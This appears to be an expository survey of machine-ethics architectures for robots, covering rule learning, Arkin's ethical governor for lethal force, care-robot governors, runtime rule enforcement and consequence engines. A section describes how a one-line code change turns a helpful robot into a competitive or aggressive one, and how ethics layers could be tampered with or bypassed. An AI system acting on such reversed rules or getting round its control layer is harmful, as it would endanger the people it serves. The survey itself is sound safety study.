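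Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, discuss one of the Andersons' cases. A patient refuses to take a drug on time, though it would make them a little more comfortable. A machine has to decide whether to notify a supervisor:

| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The differences are 0, 2 and −4, and the answer is not to notify, which the Andersons took from the ethics literature. From this and similar cases, their system learned that a care worker should challenge a patient's decision when it is not fully autonomous and involves either some harm or the loss of a major benefit. Unlike a weighted sum, this principle never lets a large benefit outweigh a fully autonomous choice. According to Dennis and Fisher, GenEth can also explain a decision by citing the scores and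 the principle. The Andersons later connected GenEth to a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot, which used a learned principle to choose among six actions, such as reminding a patient to take medicine or recharging itself.

The method has nothing reliable to learn from when ethicists disagree. The Andersons say machines should not make decisions in such cases, but Hooker and Kim reply that "not making a choice is itself a choice". Hooker and Kim also argue that intuitions are not arguments, that irrelevant details can sway intuitions, and that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. They admit that their evidence for the last point is indirect, because it mainly concerns whether ethicists behave consistently with their beliefs.

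They also object to numerical scores for autonomy. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by having an innocent manager sent to prison. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to prevent this, whereas −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This objection is strong against adding up scores, but weaker against the principle about challenging patients, which does not add them up.

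Hooker and Kim would instead derive duties from the coherence of an agent's reasons. An action, in their view, always has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and anyone who accepts the reasons must accept them for everybody. They propose three tests:

- The reasons must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts in the same way. A thief who steals a watch because the shop has no security fails, because the shop would install security if everyone did this.
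- The action must not interfere with other people's coherent plans without their informed consent.
- Among the actions that pass both tests, the agent must choose one that it can reasonably believe will do the most good.

For the patient who refuses the drug, this approach gives the opposite answer from the Andersons'. Notifying the supervisor does some good and doesn't stop the patient from doing anything, so the machine should notify. If notifying would make the patient lose some privileges, the machine would first need informed consent to the policy.

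The second test seems to rule out entering the bedroom without prior consent, even when the probability of a fall is 50%. A resident may plan to be alone unless they have fallen. The robot acts on an alarm, which can sound when nobody has fallen, so its rule can interfere with that plan. Getting consent when residents move in would solve this, but the test's result doesn't depend on how likely a false alarm is. People also still have to describe the reasons for each action and estimate how much good it will do, which may bring back some of the judgement that Hooker and Kim wanted to remove from the scores.

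### Values that cannot be compared

A more basic objection is that there is no exchange rate between privacy and rescue. Suppose neither entering nor calling seems better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to one, such as entering more quietly, should make it the better option. If it doesn't, the original options were not equal, and no pair of numbers can represent them correctly. A partial order can, because it can leave two options unranked. In the obstacle example, C was better than D, but B was neither better nor worse than either.

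The usual reply is that the robot must act anyway. A robot that waits at the door because it cannot compare the options has in effect chosen to delay help. Rulebooks therefore have no category for impossible situations, and Censi and colleagues say that a robot whose options are all terrible must "choose the least catastrophic option".

This reply shows that the robot needs a way to decide, but not that all values fit on one scale. A robot could use a partial order to eliminate clearly worse options, then choose among the rest using, for example, a default or a person's instructions. In the care home, residents could give these instructions, since the same person bears both the intrusion and the delay. Staff could ask each new resident how likely a fall should be before the robot enters.

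That solution doesn't work for the car and the cyclist, because whichever side set the weights would be choosing risks for the other. Censi and colleagues want public debate and regulation, not engineers, to settle safety and liability priorities. Paulo and Kirchmair likewise argue in a later book, reviewed by Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, that the public must decide whom self-driving cars should save.

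## Rule layers that veto or replace a robot's actions

However people rank the rules, software has to make the robot follow that ranking. The most direct way is to stop a bad action just before it reaches the motors. The ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin built with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in 2009, works this way. Some later designs can also replace the action with a different one.

### One cycle of the ethical governor

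The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engines, a device that kept the engine within safe limits. Arkin's version controls only one kind of action. The prototype ran on a simulated unmanned aircraft, and whenever the aircraft's controller proposed to use lethal force, the governor went through these steps:

1. It turns the proposal, the sensor data and information about the mission into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It does this afresh for every proposal.
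2. It retrieves all the active constraints from memory.
3. It checks the prohibitions. If the condition of any prohibition is true, it blocks the proposal.
4. It checks the obligations. If no obligation calls for force in this situation, it also blocks the proposal.
5. It estimates the harm to bystanders and buildings, and searches for the version of the action that does the least. The harm must stay below a limit that depends on how much military importance a human has assigned to the target. If no version meets the limit and all the prohibitions, it blocks the proposal.
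6. It passes on the approved version, or else replaces the proposal with an action that uses no force. If it blocks a proposal, it reports which constraint was responsible, so that the planner or a human commander can look for an alternative.

In this design, an obligation serves, unusually, as an extra condition for permission, because the governor cannot make the controller attack anything. Force is forbidden unless a rule requires it, which is stricter than forbidding it unless somebody has permitted it.

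Each constraint is a small record. Here is the one that protects cultural landmarks:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Activity | Active |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Logical form | The target has been identified AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

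The design also includes a classification, which the program uses to order constraints. The descriptions are for human readers, and only the logical form determines whether the prohibition applies. The descriptions and the logical form do not match exactly, because the law protects the property itself but the formula rules out any target near it. Somebody has to decide how close "near" is and what counts as a landmark. The prototype included cemeteries, which the description does not mention.

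The design stores constraints from the laws of war in long-term memory and constraints for a particular mission in short-term memory. Changing the laws-of-war constraints requires special "two-key" permission.

### What the simulations showed

Arkin and colleagues described two simulated scenarios in detail. In one, the aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside the area where the mission allowed attacks. The controller proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because of the constraint on cultural landmarks. In the other, the target was close to a hospital and an apartment building. No prohibition ruled out the attack altogether and an obligation applied, so the governor searched for a version that would damage neither building. It found one and permitted the attack, although it might have killed the people in a nearby taxi.

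The researchers had the controller propose force against every enemy target it identified so that the governor would have something to block. The harm estimates and limits were also hypothetical. At the highest level of military importance, the table of limits allowed high collateral damage, so the person who assigned that level would effectively have switched off the collateral damage limit.

The scenarios show that the governor can apply its rules when it has the right facts. Its designers call it a "major assumption" that a robot can accurately tell legitimate targets from other people in war. The governor blocks an attack if the certainty of the identification falls below a threshold set before the mission, but a wrong identification can still score above that threshold. The cultural-landmark rule also depends on a complete map. If a cemetery were missing from the map, the system would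 presumably generate no statement that the target is near one, and the prohibition would not apply.

In the 2017 Robohub interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin said that the team never intended to field the system, and that such systems should operate only in very narrow situations because nobody can encode all the laws of war. Another component, modelled on guilt, responds when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted. The robot becomes less likely to use the weapon again in similar circumstances, and eventually stops attacking altogether. This may limit repeated errors, but it takes effect only after the first error has harmed somebody.

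### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin later adapted the design for health care with Jaeeun Shim. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* describes a robot that sits with a person who has Parkinson's disease and their caregiver. The disease can stop people from controlling their facial muscles, so caregivers may misread a blank expression and treat the patient with less respect. The robot is meant to step in when the conversation threatens someone's dignity.

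This governor monitors two people instead of the robot's own proposals. A yes-or-no verdict would be of no use, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules and added a field for the robot's response. They drew up six rules from clinical manuals:

| Rule | What the robot detects |
|---|---|
| The patient must not yell | A voice well above the patient's average for longer than a set time |
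| The patient must not use foul language | More than a set number of offensive words |
| The patient must not interrupt | Speech that overlaps the caregiver's, apart from sounds such as "uh-huh" |
| The patient must not withdraw | Silence or a very quiet voice for longer than a set time |
| The patient must stay for the whole session | An empty seat for longer than a set time |
| Everyone must stay safe | A situation on a list of risks drawn partly from the patient's medical history |

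If several rules apply, the robot follows a fixed priority order with safety first, and chooses at random between rules of equal rank. It then combines a sentence such as "Let's calm down now" with a gesture. It also records which responses have failed so it does not keep repeating them.

These rules show how much of a concept like dignity can be lost when it is reduced to sensor readings. The robot measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes, so a patient who arrives upset would set a high baseline and could then shout without triggering the rule. The rule about withdrawal has a worse problem, because Parkinson's disease often makes people's voices quieter. The robot may mistake this symptom for reluctance to talk, which is the same kind of misreading it is supposed to prevent.

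An expert in occupational therapy reviewed the rules and asked that safety come first and that responses not blame the patient. The researchers then put the governor on a humanoid robot and, according to Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, showed videos of its interventions to people aged 60 or older. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) describes four such videos, in which actors portrayed problems and a Nao robot intervened. Participants considered the safety intervention the most appropriate. The rules covered only the patient's behaviour and the robot always addressed the patient, but participants wanted it to be subtler and to let the caregiver resolve the problem.

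Their reaction points to a gap in the rules. A caregiver who talks over a patient or speaks to them harshly can damage the patient's dignity at least as much as the patient's own shouting, but five of the six rules don't cover the caregiver's behavior. Shim and Arkin's rules closely follow manuals on how professionals should handle difficult patients, which may explain the omission.

### Ethical constraints in mission orders

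Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) at the US Naval Postgraduate School argue in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* that an unmanned submarine can follow orders that include legal and ethical limits, as naval crews already do. In their view, a robot doesn't need a new kind of moral reasoning.

Their software has three levels modelled on a ship's crew. The lowest controls the rudder and engine, like junior sailors. The middle level carries out tasks such as searching an area, like the officers on watch, and keeps the world model. The highest level corresponds to the commanding officer. It handles no numbers at all, and chooses the next task only from whether the previous one succeeded or failed. One set of orders reads roughly as follows:

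- Search area A. If this succeeds, take a sample there. If it fails, search area B.
- After taking the sample, search area B. If sampling fails, go to the recovery point.
- After searching area B, meet another vehicle, whether or not the search succeeded.
- After the meeting succeeds or fails, go to the recovery point.

These orders allow only 18 sequences of success and failure, including whether the vehicle reaches the recovery point. A person can therefore test every sequence before the mission by playing the part of the vehicle and answering the program's prompts. Brutzman and colleagues consider this testing important for legal responsibility, because an officer who has seen every sequence the orders allow can reasonably be held accountable for the orders.

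Ethical constraints become conditions that must hold before each task starts and while it continues. If a task would break a constraint, it counts as failed and the vehicle moves to whatever its orders specify next. The vehicle can also abort the mission or ask a human commander. For example, if an enemy submarine escapes into a protected marine reserve, the commander could decide whether to follow it.

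The orders are in structured English, so people who are not programmers can check them. A careful reader might find an error in the published example. If the vehicle cannot search area A ethically, a constraint sends it to goal 4, which in the original numbering is the meeting with the other vehicle, but in the published test the vehicle goes to area B.

In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) later gave each task a third possible outcome, for cases in which the vehicle detects that continuing would break a constraint. For example, if the care-home robot can't deliver a glass of water, it should report a fault when the door is jammed, but leave the glass outside when the resident hasn't consented to its entry. If both cases were recorded simply as "failed", they would lead to the same next step.

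The 2022 version also translates missions into a formal vocabulary called an ontology, which lets software check them for errors. The software can confirm that each vehicle can do its tasks and that it can recognise when it is about to break any of its constraints. But a person has to enter these abilities. If somebody records that the submarine can recognise a marine reserve, the mission can pass the check even if the submarine's sensors can't recognise one. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the submarine has this ability.

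The ontology language that Brutzman and colleagues chose causes another difficulty because it treats its list of facts as possibly incomplete. A restriction meant to reject a mission with a missing part can instead lead the software to infer that the part exists but is unlisted. They were looking for an alternative that would check missions more strictly.

### SLEEC@run.time

The designs so far use rules that their developers wrote in their own formats. SLEEC@run.time, the enforcement software by De Sanctis and colleagues, instead runs rules in the "unless" format that lawyers and ethicists can help write. It surrounds the robot's ordinary software with a loop of four activities:

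- **Monitor:** it reads the robot's sensors and converts the data into the conditions in the rules. For example, "the room is too warm" becomes true at 26°C.
- **Analyse:** when a condition changes, it works out which rules apply.
- **Plan:** it produces the list of obligations that follow from those rules.
- **Execute:** it translates each obligation into tasks and sends them to the robot, where they override the tasks already planned.

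A single program, the enforcer, does the analysis and planning by running a model of the rules. The model is an abstract state machine, which moves from one state to the next by applying "if" statements to its current data. At every step it clears the previous obligations, reads the current conditions and evaluates all the rules at once, following at most one branch of each. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for the firefighting drone. The drone must sound an alarm when it starts filming, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35°C. If the drone starts filming near a person at 20°C, the model follows the middle branch and outputs "go home". At 40°C it follows the last branch and outputs nothing.

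This kind of model has two advantages. Engineers check for contradictions in the same version that runs, and an administrator can upload a new model while the system is running, without changing the robot's own software. A care home could correct a faulty rule the same afternoon, or use different rules for different residents. But a careless or malicious change would take effect just as quickly, so Arkin's two-key permission would be a sensible precaution.

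De Sanctis and colleagues tested the software on the nine rules for their rehabilitation robot. They generated 750 cases by giving every condition a random value, and worked out in advance which obligations the rules implied. The software produced the expected obligations in all 750. After conditions changed, the robot received an obligation in 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Running the rules took an average of 1.68 milliseconds, and communication and other processing took the rest.

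A robot moving at one metre per second travels about 8 centimetres in 76 milliseconds, which matters at a bedroom door but not for most of the nine rules. The 76 milliseconds don't include the time the robot needs to act. De Sanctis and colleagues note that a robot must first reach a stable state in which it can safely change tasks. This could take several seconds if the robot is helping a patient stand up.

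To test how the delay grows with the number of clauses, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial rule sets, each with between 20 and 1,200 clauses, and ran 50 cases on each. The running time rose almost with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled it. This seems unlikely to be a problem soon, because their own nine rules contain 23 clauses, and the largest published set they compared contains about 58 and would take about 15 milliseconds to run.

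The 750 cases test only whether the software follows its rules. If the robot followed rule S2 and showed another exercise to the patient with the sore knee, the test would count this as a success, whether or not the rule was right. A test program simulated all the sensor readings and stood in for the robot's motors, so the trial could not show whether a real robot would notice that a patient was in pain.

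De Sanctis and colleagues also ran rule S2 on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed an exercise and, when the conditions called for it, asked on its screen how the user wanted to continue. This shows that the software can control a real robot, but the demonstration covered only one rule and didn't measure delay. The version on ARI also lacked time limits, so it couldn't enforce the one-minute rest that S2 requires before the next exercise.

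### What a veto cannot do

These designs differ mainly in what they can do besides blocking an action:

| Design | What triggers it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | A proposal to use force | Allow, adjust or block the proposal |
| Caregiver governor | The behaviour of the people in the room | Choose words and gestures from a fixed list |
| Mission orders | A task that would break a constraint | Switch to another task, abort or ask a commander |
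| SLEEC@run.time | A change in the conditions | Replace the current task with one that the rules require |

A veto alone can only remove options. Suppose the care-home robot has to take water to a resident who is asleep. Its planner proposes going in, and the rule layer blocks this because the resident has not consented. The planner's goal hasn't changed, so it may soon propose going in again, and the robot could get stuck at the door. Leaving the water outside would be better, but the robot can do this only if the planner generates that option or a rule requires it.

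It helps to tell the planner why a proposal failed, as Arkin's governor does. Arkin's wider design also puts ethical limits inside the individual behaviours that generate proposals, so that fewer bad ones reach the governor. Dennis and Fisher call for "proactive" rule layers, which can suggest other courses of action. The caregiver governor is an example. It intervenes only when an ethical rule prompts it to, and it can choose only from responses that its designers prepared. A rule layer could also simulate several alternatives and compare the results, but it would need a way to predict what people will do.

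A veto is also only as safe as the action that replaces the blocked one. A weapon can hold fire, which never breaks a prohibition on using force. Choosing a replacement is therefore unusually easy for weapons, even though identifying targets is extremely hard. Many other robots have no such option. A drone falls if it stops its rotors, and if the care-home robot freezes while supporting a resident who is walking to the bathroom, it could cause the fall that the rules were meant to prevent.

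Stopping can even prolong the violation that triggered the veto. Suppose a resident lets the robot into a bedroom and then tells it to leave. If the rule layer blocks every movement that would keep the robot in the room without consent, it will block the first metre towards the door, because the robot would still be inside after moving that far. The robot would then stay in the bedroom and keep breaking the rule. The designer can fix this by adding an obligation to leave by the shortest safe route, since prohibitions alone will not make the robot leave.

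Designers therefore need to choose a fallback for each situation where the rule layer might intervene. The fallback must itself follow the rules, and the robot must still be able to carry it out when something has broken. Brutzman and colleagues' submarine can usually return to base, but returning would be a poor default during a search for shipwreck survivors. The "otherwise" clauses in SLEEC rules can supply fallbacks, but people have to write them in advance, so they may fail in a situation nobody expected.

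Even a well-chosen fallback does not help with an obligation such as R2 if the planner never proposes going to the resident. SLEEC@run.time can handle this case because it issues the task itself. This makes its rules more powerful, but also makes mistakes in them more dangerous. A faulty obligation could send the robot into every bedroom in the building, while a faulty veto usually leaves it idle.

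### Should the rules be part of the operating system?

A rule layer has no effect if someone removes it or if commands can reach the motors by another route. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) therefore argue in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* that ethical control must be part of the operating system, the basic software on which all the robot's other programs depend. They compare a removable ethics program to the speed limiters in some cars. Drivers can disable these limiters with instructions from the internet, and the car still drives normally.

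In one imagined case, terrorists steal a military robot and delete its ethics software. In another, a hospital buys an "empathy" module for its robots, one of which looks after a dying man whose young daughter will be left with nothing. The robot finds a television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer who makes illegal drugs to support his family, and concludes that it should do the same.

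The proposed solution is an "ethical substrate", a layer between the robot's sensors and motors and all its higher-level programs. It would have to approve every planned action, including those from programs installed later. Ideally, it would also check each new program before installation. Every program would come with a list of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, along with the information it holds and what it can do.

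Checking each program separately is not enough, as a simplified version of the hospital case shows:

- The empathy module requires the robot to take care of the patient's needs.
- An information-gathering module has established that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to get any.
- The robot's general knowledge includes the fact that helping a person who needs money means giving them money, and that it can get money only legally or by selling drugs.
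- Selling drugs is illegal, and the designers have forbidden illegal acts.

Combining the two modules with the robot's knowledge and the designers' rule produces a contradiction, although neither module contains one by itself. The robot must help the patient, can do so only by selling drugs, and must not sell drugs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave the combined statements to a theorem prover, which found the contradiction. A substrate could then refuse to install the empathy module.

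The substrate could also try to repair the statements by making as few changes as possible. This is risky because deleting the ban on illegal acts would remove the contradiction in one change, just as deleting the duty to meet the patient's needs would. The substrate would need a list of statements it must never delete. The check also relies on each program's description of itself, but a neural network may have no accurate list of its obligations, and a badly made module could come with a false one.

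Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that they had no access to the operating systems of medical or military robots. They also note that proving an operating system works correctly is already difficult, that few people are trained to do it, and that adding a powerful ethical logic would make it harder. Their system at the time did not meet their requirement. It had four reasoning layers, from quick checks to slow and expressive logics, which the robot's main software used only when a situation seemed ethically significant. If the software failed to recognise such a situation, the deeper layers never ran.

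Others argue for a separate module instead, because engineers can verify it on its own, as with Dennis and Fisher's arbiter, and add it to an existing robot. Arkin described the governor as a "bolt on" component for this second reason. De Sanctis and colleagues can also change their rules without changing the robot's mission software. Updating an operating system is slower and riskier, so a mistaken rule inside one might stay in force for longer.

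These arguments are compatible because they concern different properties. Dennis and Fisher want the rules to be separate from other code, while Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want them to be impossible to bypass. A small, separate program can have both properties if every command to the motors must pass through it. The substrate is a layer of this kind. More detailed reasoning about residents and their preferences could then run in a module above it that staff can update, while the lower layer enforces a few rules that rarely change.

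A thief with enough skill and time could defeat either arrangement by replacing the whole operating system. But most threats to a care-home robot are more ordinary, such as a technician who turns off the rule layer during a repair and forgets to turn it back on. A robot designed not to move without its rule layer would stay still until someone turned the layer back on.

It would also need a plan for losing contact with the rule layer during a task. In De Sanctis and colleagues' timing tests, the enforcer ran on a separate computer and communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi. If a similar connection failed in a care home, a robot that carried on would be acting without ethical rules, and one that stopped immediately might let go of a resident. The layer on the robot would therefore need at least enough rules to finish supporting the resident, move clear and call for help.

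## Rule layers that simulate consequences before acting

To choose between actions, a rule layer needs predictions of their consequences, which often depend on what people do next. If a care-home resident is walking towards a wet floor, for example, it is safe for a robot to stand still only if the resident stops in time. Some rule layers therefore simulate the robot and the people around it before each decision, and apply their rules to the predicted results.

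### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call such a simulation a "consequence engine". It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can also work without it. Each cycle has four steps:

1. List the actions that the robot could take next.
2. Simulate each action, starting from the current positions of the robot, the people and the hazards.
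3. Score how dangerous each outcome is for the robot and for each person.
4. Apply an ethical rule to the scores and pass the preferred actions to the controller.

In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
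|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it selects the action least dangerous for the person. Here the robot moves ahead and right, because a collision is less dangerous for the person than a fall. A layer that vetoed all collisions would have blocked this action.

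Because "stand still" is one of the simulated actions, the rule can also count the harm of doing nothing, which a veto cannot. But when the options differ in how much they harm the person, the rule gives the robot's own safety no weight, so the robot would go into the hole even if that only spared the person a slightly harder bump.

### Rescues by wheeled robots

Winfield and colleagues tested the design on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One had the consequence engine, and a second played the person. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in the software. The second robot could not detect the hole, but it steered away from anything nearby, so the first robot could save the second robot by getting in its way.

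Every half-second, the engine described in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) simulated moving the robot to each of about 30 points on a grid. It then scored each move with a weighted sum of progress towards the robot's goal, danger to the robot, danger to the "humans" and how close the move would bring the robot to them.

When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole every time. With one "human", it prevented the fall in every run, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs. With two "humans" heading for the hole at once, it rescued both in 3 of 33 runs, one in 16, and neither in 14.

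In a 2014 blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield reports that the robot had time to save one of the two "humans" even in the runs where it saved neither. Videos showed it setting off towards one, detecting danger to the other, turning, and reaching neither in time. The engine started afresh every half-second with no record of its last choice, so a small change in the robots' positions could reverse the decision.

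The team chose not to include a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. That is a good reason not to let engineers decide whose safety matters more, but a rule such as "finish the rescue you have started" favours no one in advance. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov had already described this solution in a later novel, in which robots facing a tie choose at random and stick to their choice.

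### The humanoid version

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a similar layer for the Nao humanoid that follows Asimov's three laws. A second Nao played the human. The arena had two marked spots, one of them designated as dangerous.

The layer works out which spot the "human" is heading for from the direction of its gaze. It then considers up to five destinations for the robot: the two spots, and three points along the human's predicted path. For each one, it assumes that both robots walk in straight lines and stop if they come within half a metre of each other. It converts each robot's final distance from the danger, d metres, into a safety value:

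s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives a value of 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the human's value is 0.75 or less (a distance of about 36 cm), it becomes the action's entire score. If it is higher, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot obeys any order. The layer switches to the best option only if that option beats the next best by at least 0.2, which reduces switching back and forth over trivial differences.

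Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments, with five trials of each, and the robot behaved as the laws require:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| It was heading for the dangerous spot, with no order | Went to the safe spot instead |
| The human ordered it to the dangerous spot | Obeyed |
| The human walked towards the dangerous spot | Blocked the human, then went to its own goal |
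| The same, but the human had ordered the robot to the other spot | Blocked the human first, then obeyed |

The 2016 preprint *An architecture for ethical robots* describes a further test that went less well. Two "humans" walked towards two different dangerous spots at different speeds. The robot always saved the slower one, who was farther from danger, because the layer chose the single action with the highest total safety value for both humans, and stopping someone far from danger scored higher than stopping someone close to it.

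A lifeguard would normally help the person in more urgent danger first, since there may be time to reach the other afterwards. The layer could not prioritize rescues this way because it never evaluated two in sequence. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen the problem, even though their scoring rule was only a few lines long.

### Reasons instead of a single score

A single score also makes it hard to find out why a robot did something. In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, replaced it with a BDI agent, a program whose decisions are written in terms of explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The layer still simulates each option, but it keeps the measurements separate and compares the options one law at a time:

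1. Which option keeps the human farther from danger?
2. Which brings the robot closer to where a human ordered it to go?
3. Which keeps the robot farther from danger?
4. If the options are still tied, which gives the robot longer to wait at the point where it will meet the human? (If the human is already close to danger, the layer prefers the shorter walk.)

If two options are both good enough on one question, for example because both keep the human at least 1.5 metres from danger, they count as tied and the robot compares them on the next question. Without this tolerance in the strict priority order, a one-centimetre difference in the human's distance from danger could override a command.

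The layer can also request new options. It begins with the tasks the robot's controller suggests. If all of them would leave the human too close to danger, the layer adds the belief that it needs other tasks. This belief triggers a planner, which proposes three points where the robot could intercept the human. The e-puck's engine instead had to simulate every point on its grid, which would be impractical in a whole building.

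An "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, logs the options, measurements, beliefs, rules and comparisons behind each decision. In one experiment, the human was walking towards danger and the layer had five options. It ruled out three because they left the human too close to the danger, then chose the one of the other two that kept the robot safer. An investigator could read this reasoning from the log, whereas a log of weighted scores would show only that one number was higher than another. If the robot had misjudged where the human was going, the log would also show the false belief that led to the mistake.

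Bremner and colleagues repeated the four earlier situations on Nao robots, and the robot again obeyed the laws. In a fifth experiment, they switched on the tie-breaking rules and reduced the distance that counted as dangerous. The robot chose a later meeting point and reached the human's path ahead of the human, instead of approaching from the side as before. Arriving early made up for errors in the predicted walking times.

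Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial of each experiment, so the results show that the design can work but give little evidence of how often it fails. The planner's three points also suit only this kind of task, and they acknowledge that other settings would need a more general method. Explicit rules have the practical advantage that a model checker can search them for errors.

### Reversing the robot's ethics

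Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used a similar layer to show how easily somebody could misuse it. One Nao, playing a human, had to choose between two buttons, one of which brought a reward and the other a penalty. A second Nao was told which button was correct. It could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either one. For each action, the layer calculated how good the outcome would be for the human, q_h, and for the robot, q_e. The researchers then changed the single line of code that combined these values:

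| Version | Value to maximise | If the human heads for the correct button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | q_e | Takes the correct button, blocking the human | Takes the correct button |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

They ran each combination three times. The aggressive robot gained nothing from its behaviour, but the human lost every time.

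Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", because helping and harming people require the same predictions. But they conclude that the risk of tampering raises "serious doubts over the wisdom" of building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots. A dishonest manufacturer could program a robot to exploit its users, a technician could choose the wrong settings, or a hacker could reverse the ethics of a whole fleet of cars. They accept that hackers can also attack robots without explicit ethics, but argue that turning those robots into weapons is much harder. In an ethical robot, a few rules control everything, so an attacker has to change very little.

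This argument is weaker than it looks, because somebody who can rewrite a car's ethical rules can probably also send commands to its steering, which is enough to hurt people. An attacker would benefit most from the layer's ability to predict what people will do, but robots that move among people need some of this ability anyway. Removing the ethical rules would therefore leave much of the danger in place and lose the rescues they make possible. The aggressive robot also succeeded partly because the "human" always followed its advice, while a real person would probably stop listening after losing twice.

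The demonstration is more worrying for layers that can start actions than for those that can only block them. A reversed veto layer can let bad proposals through, but only if the planner makes them. A substrate like Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's could still block the worst actions.

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest encrypting the rules, or having the robot confirm them with a secure server and switch off its explicit ethics if the check fails. With the second approach, an attacker could disable the ethics by breaking the connection. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that technical measures would stop a determined attacker, and they call for regulation.

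### People, time and privacy

The experiments made the behaviour of the robots standing in for humans unusually easy to predict. In the 2017 study, the Nao playing the human walked at most about 3 cm per second, and the layer updated its predictions once a second. A person walking at one metre per second would cover a metre between updates. Overhead cameras supplied every robot's position, and the researchers told the robot running the layer where the danger was.

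The layers also assume that people walk straight towards a goal and stop when a robot gets close. Frequent updates correct small errors, but they help less if a resident suddenly turns back for their glasses or trips over the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that a robot needs a model of people only for the job it does, and cite one that predicts when a shop robot should approach a customer. A care home could similarly collect data on how its residents walk, though the least predictable residents may also be the most likely to fall.

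Computing time limits how far ahead a robot can look. The e-puck's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could cover 300 simulated seconds, enough to follow 30 actions for 10 seconds each. Looking a minute ahead would have left time for only five actions. The simulator ran on a laptop because it was too demanding for the robot's own computer.

Some harms take much longer than a minute to develop. A robot that fetches everything for a resident may prevent a fall each time, but over several months the resident may lose the strength to walk. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises governors and consequence engines for judging single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far the robot's behaviour departs from what is acceptable. This could reveal a slow decline in standards, but only if each small departure is counted, and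 fetching a glass of water probably wouldn't count as one.

Other harms do not appear in a physical simulation. Suppose the care-home robot enters a sleeping resident's room without consent, looks around and leaves quietly. The simulation would predict no injury, but the robot would have broken R1. Designers could count the seconds it spends in the room as a harm, but the simulation would then only be measuring a violation they had already defined. Winfield acknowledges in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* that it is much harder to see how to build a robot whose ethics rest on duties than one that estimates consequences.

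Bremner and colleagues mention privacy, dignity and free will as concerns, but their layer can use only numerical measurements. Free will is a problem even in cases like the hole example, because the simulator can't distinguish a resident who deliberately walks towards a steep garden path from one who hasn't noticed it, so the robot would block both.

### What learned world models change

Engineers wrote these simulators by hand. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict what will happen after a robot moves, often by generating images of the result. These learned world models can cover situations that nobody has programmed, and some are fast enough to use while the robot works.

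In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a network that proposes a robot arm's next movements and generates a rough image of the outcome. A second, smaller network estimates the risk in 32 milliseconds, and the arm backs away if the risk is too high. They trained this second network on about 25,000 short movements, labelled by what happened when the robot carried them out. The hazards included collisions, dropped objects and a knife moving towards a hand. The check reduced the share of simulated trials with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering the success rate. On a real arm, it cut staged hazards from 43 to 6 in 60 trials.

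This system detects a bad action and retreats, whereas a consequence engine also has to choose the best of several actions. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) found that learned models are much worse at choosing than at detecting. Bolla had robot-control networks propose up to 16 movements at a time and used an exact copy of the simulated world to select the safest. On two sets of benchmark tasks, this raised the share of attempts without a safety violation by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points.

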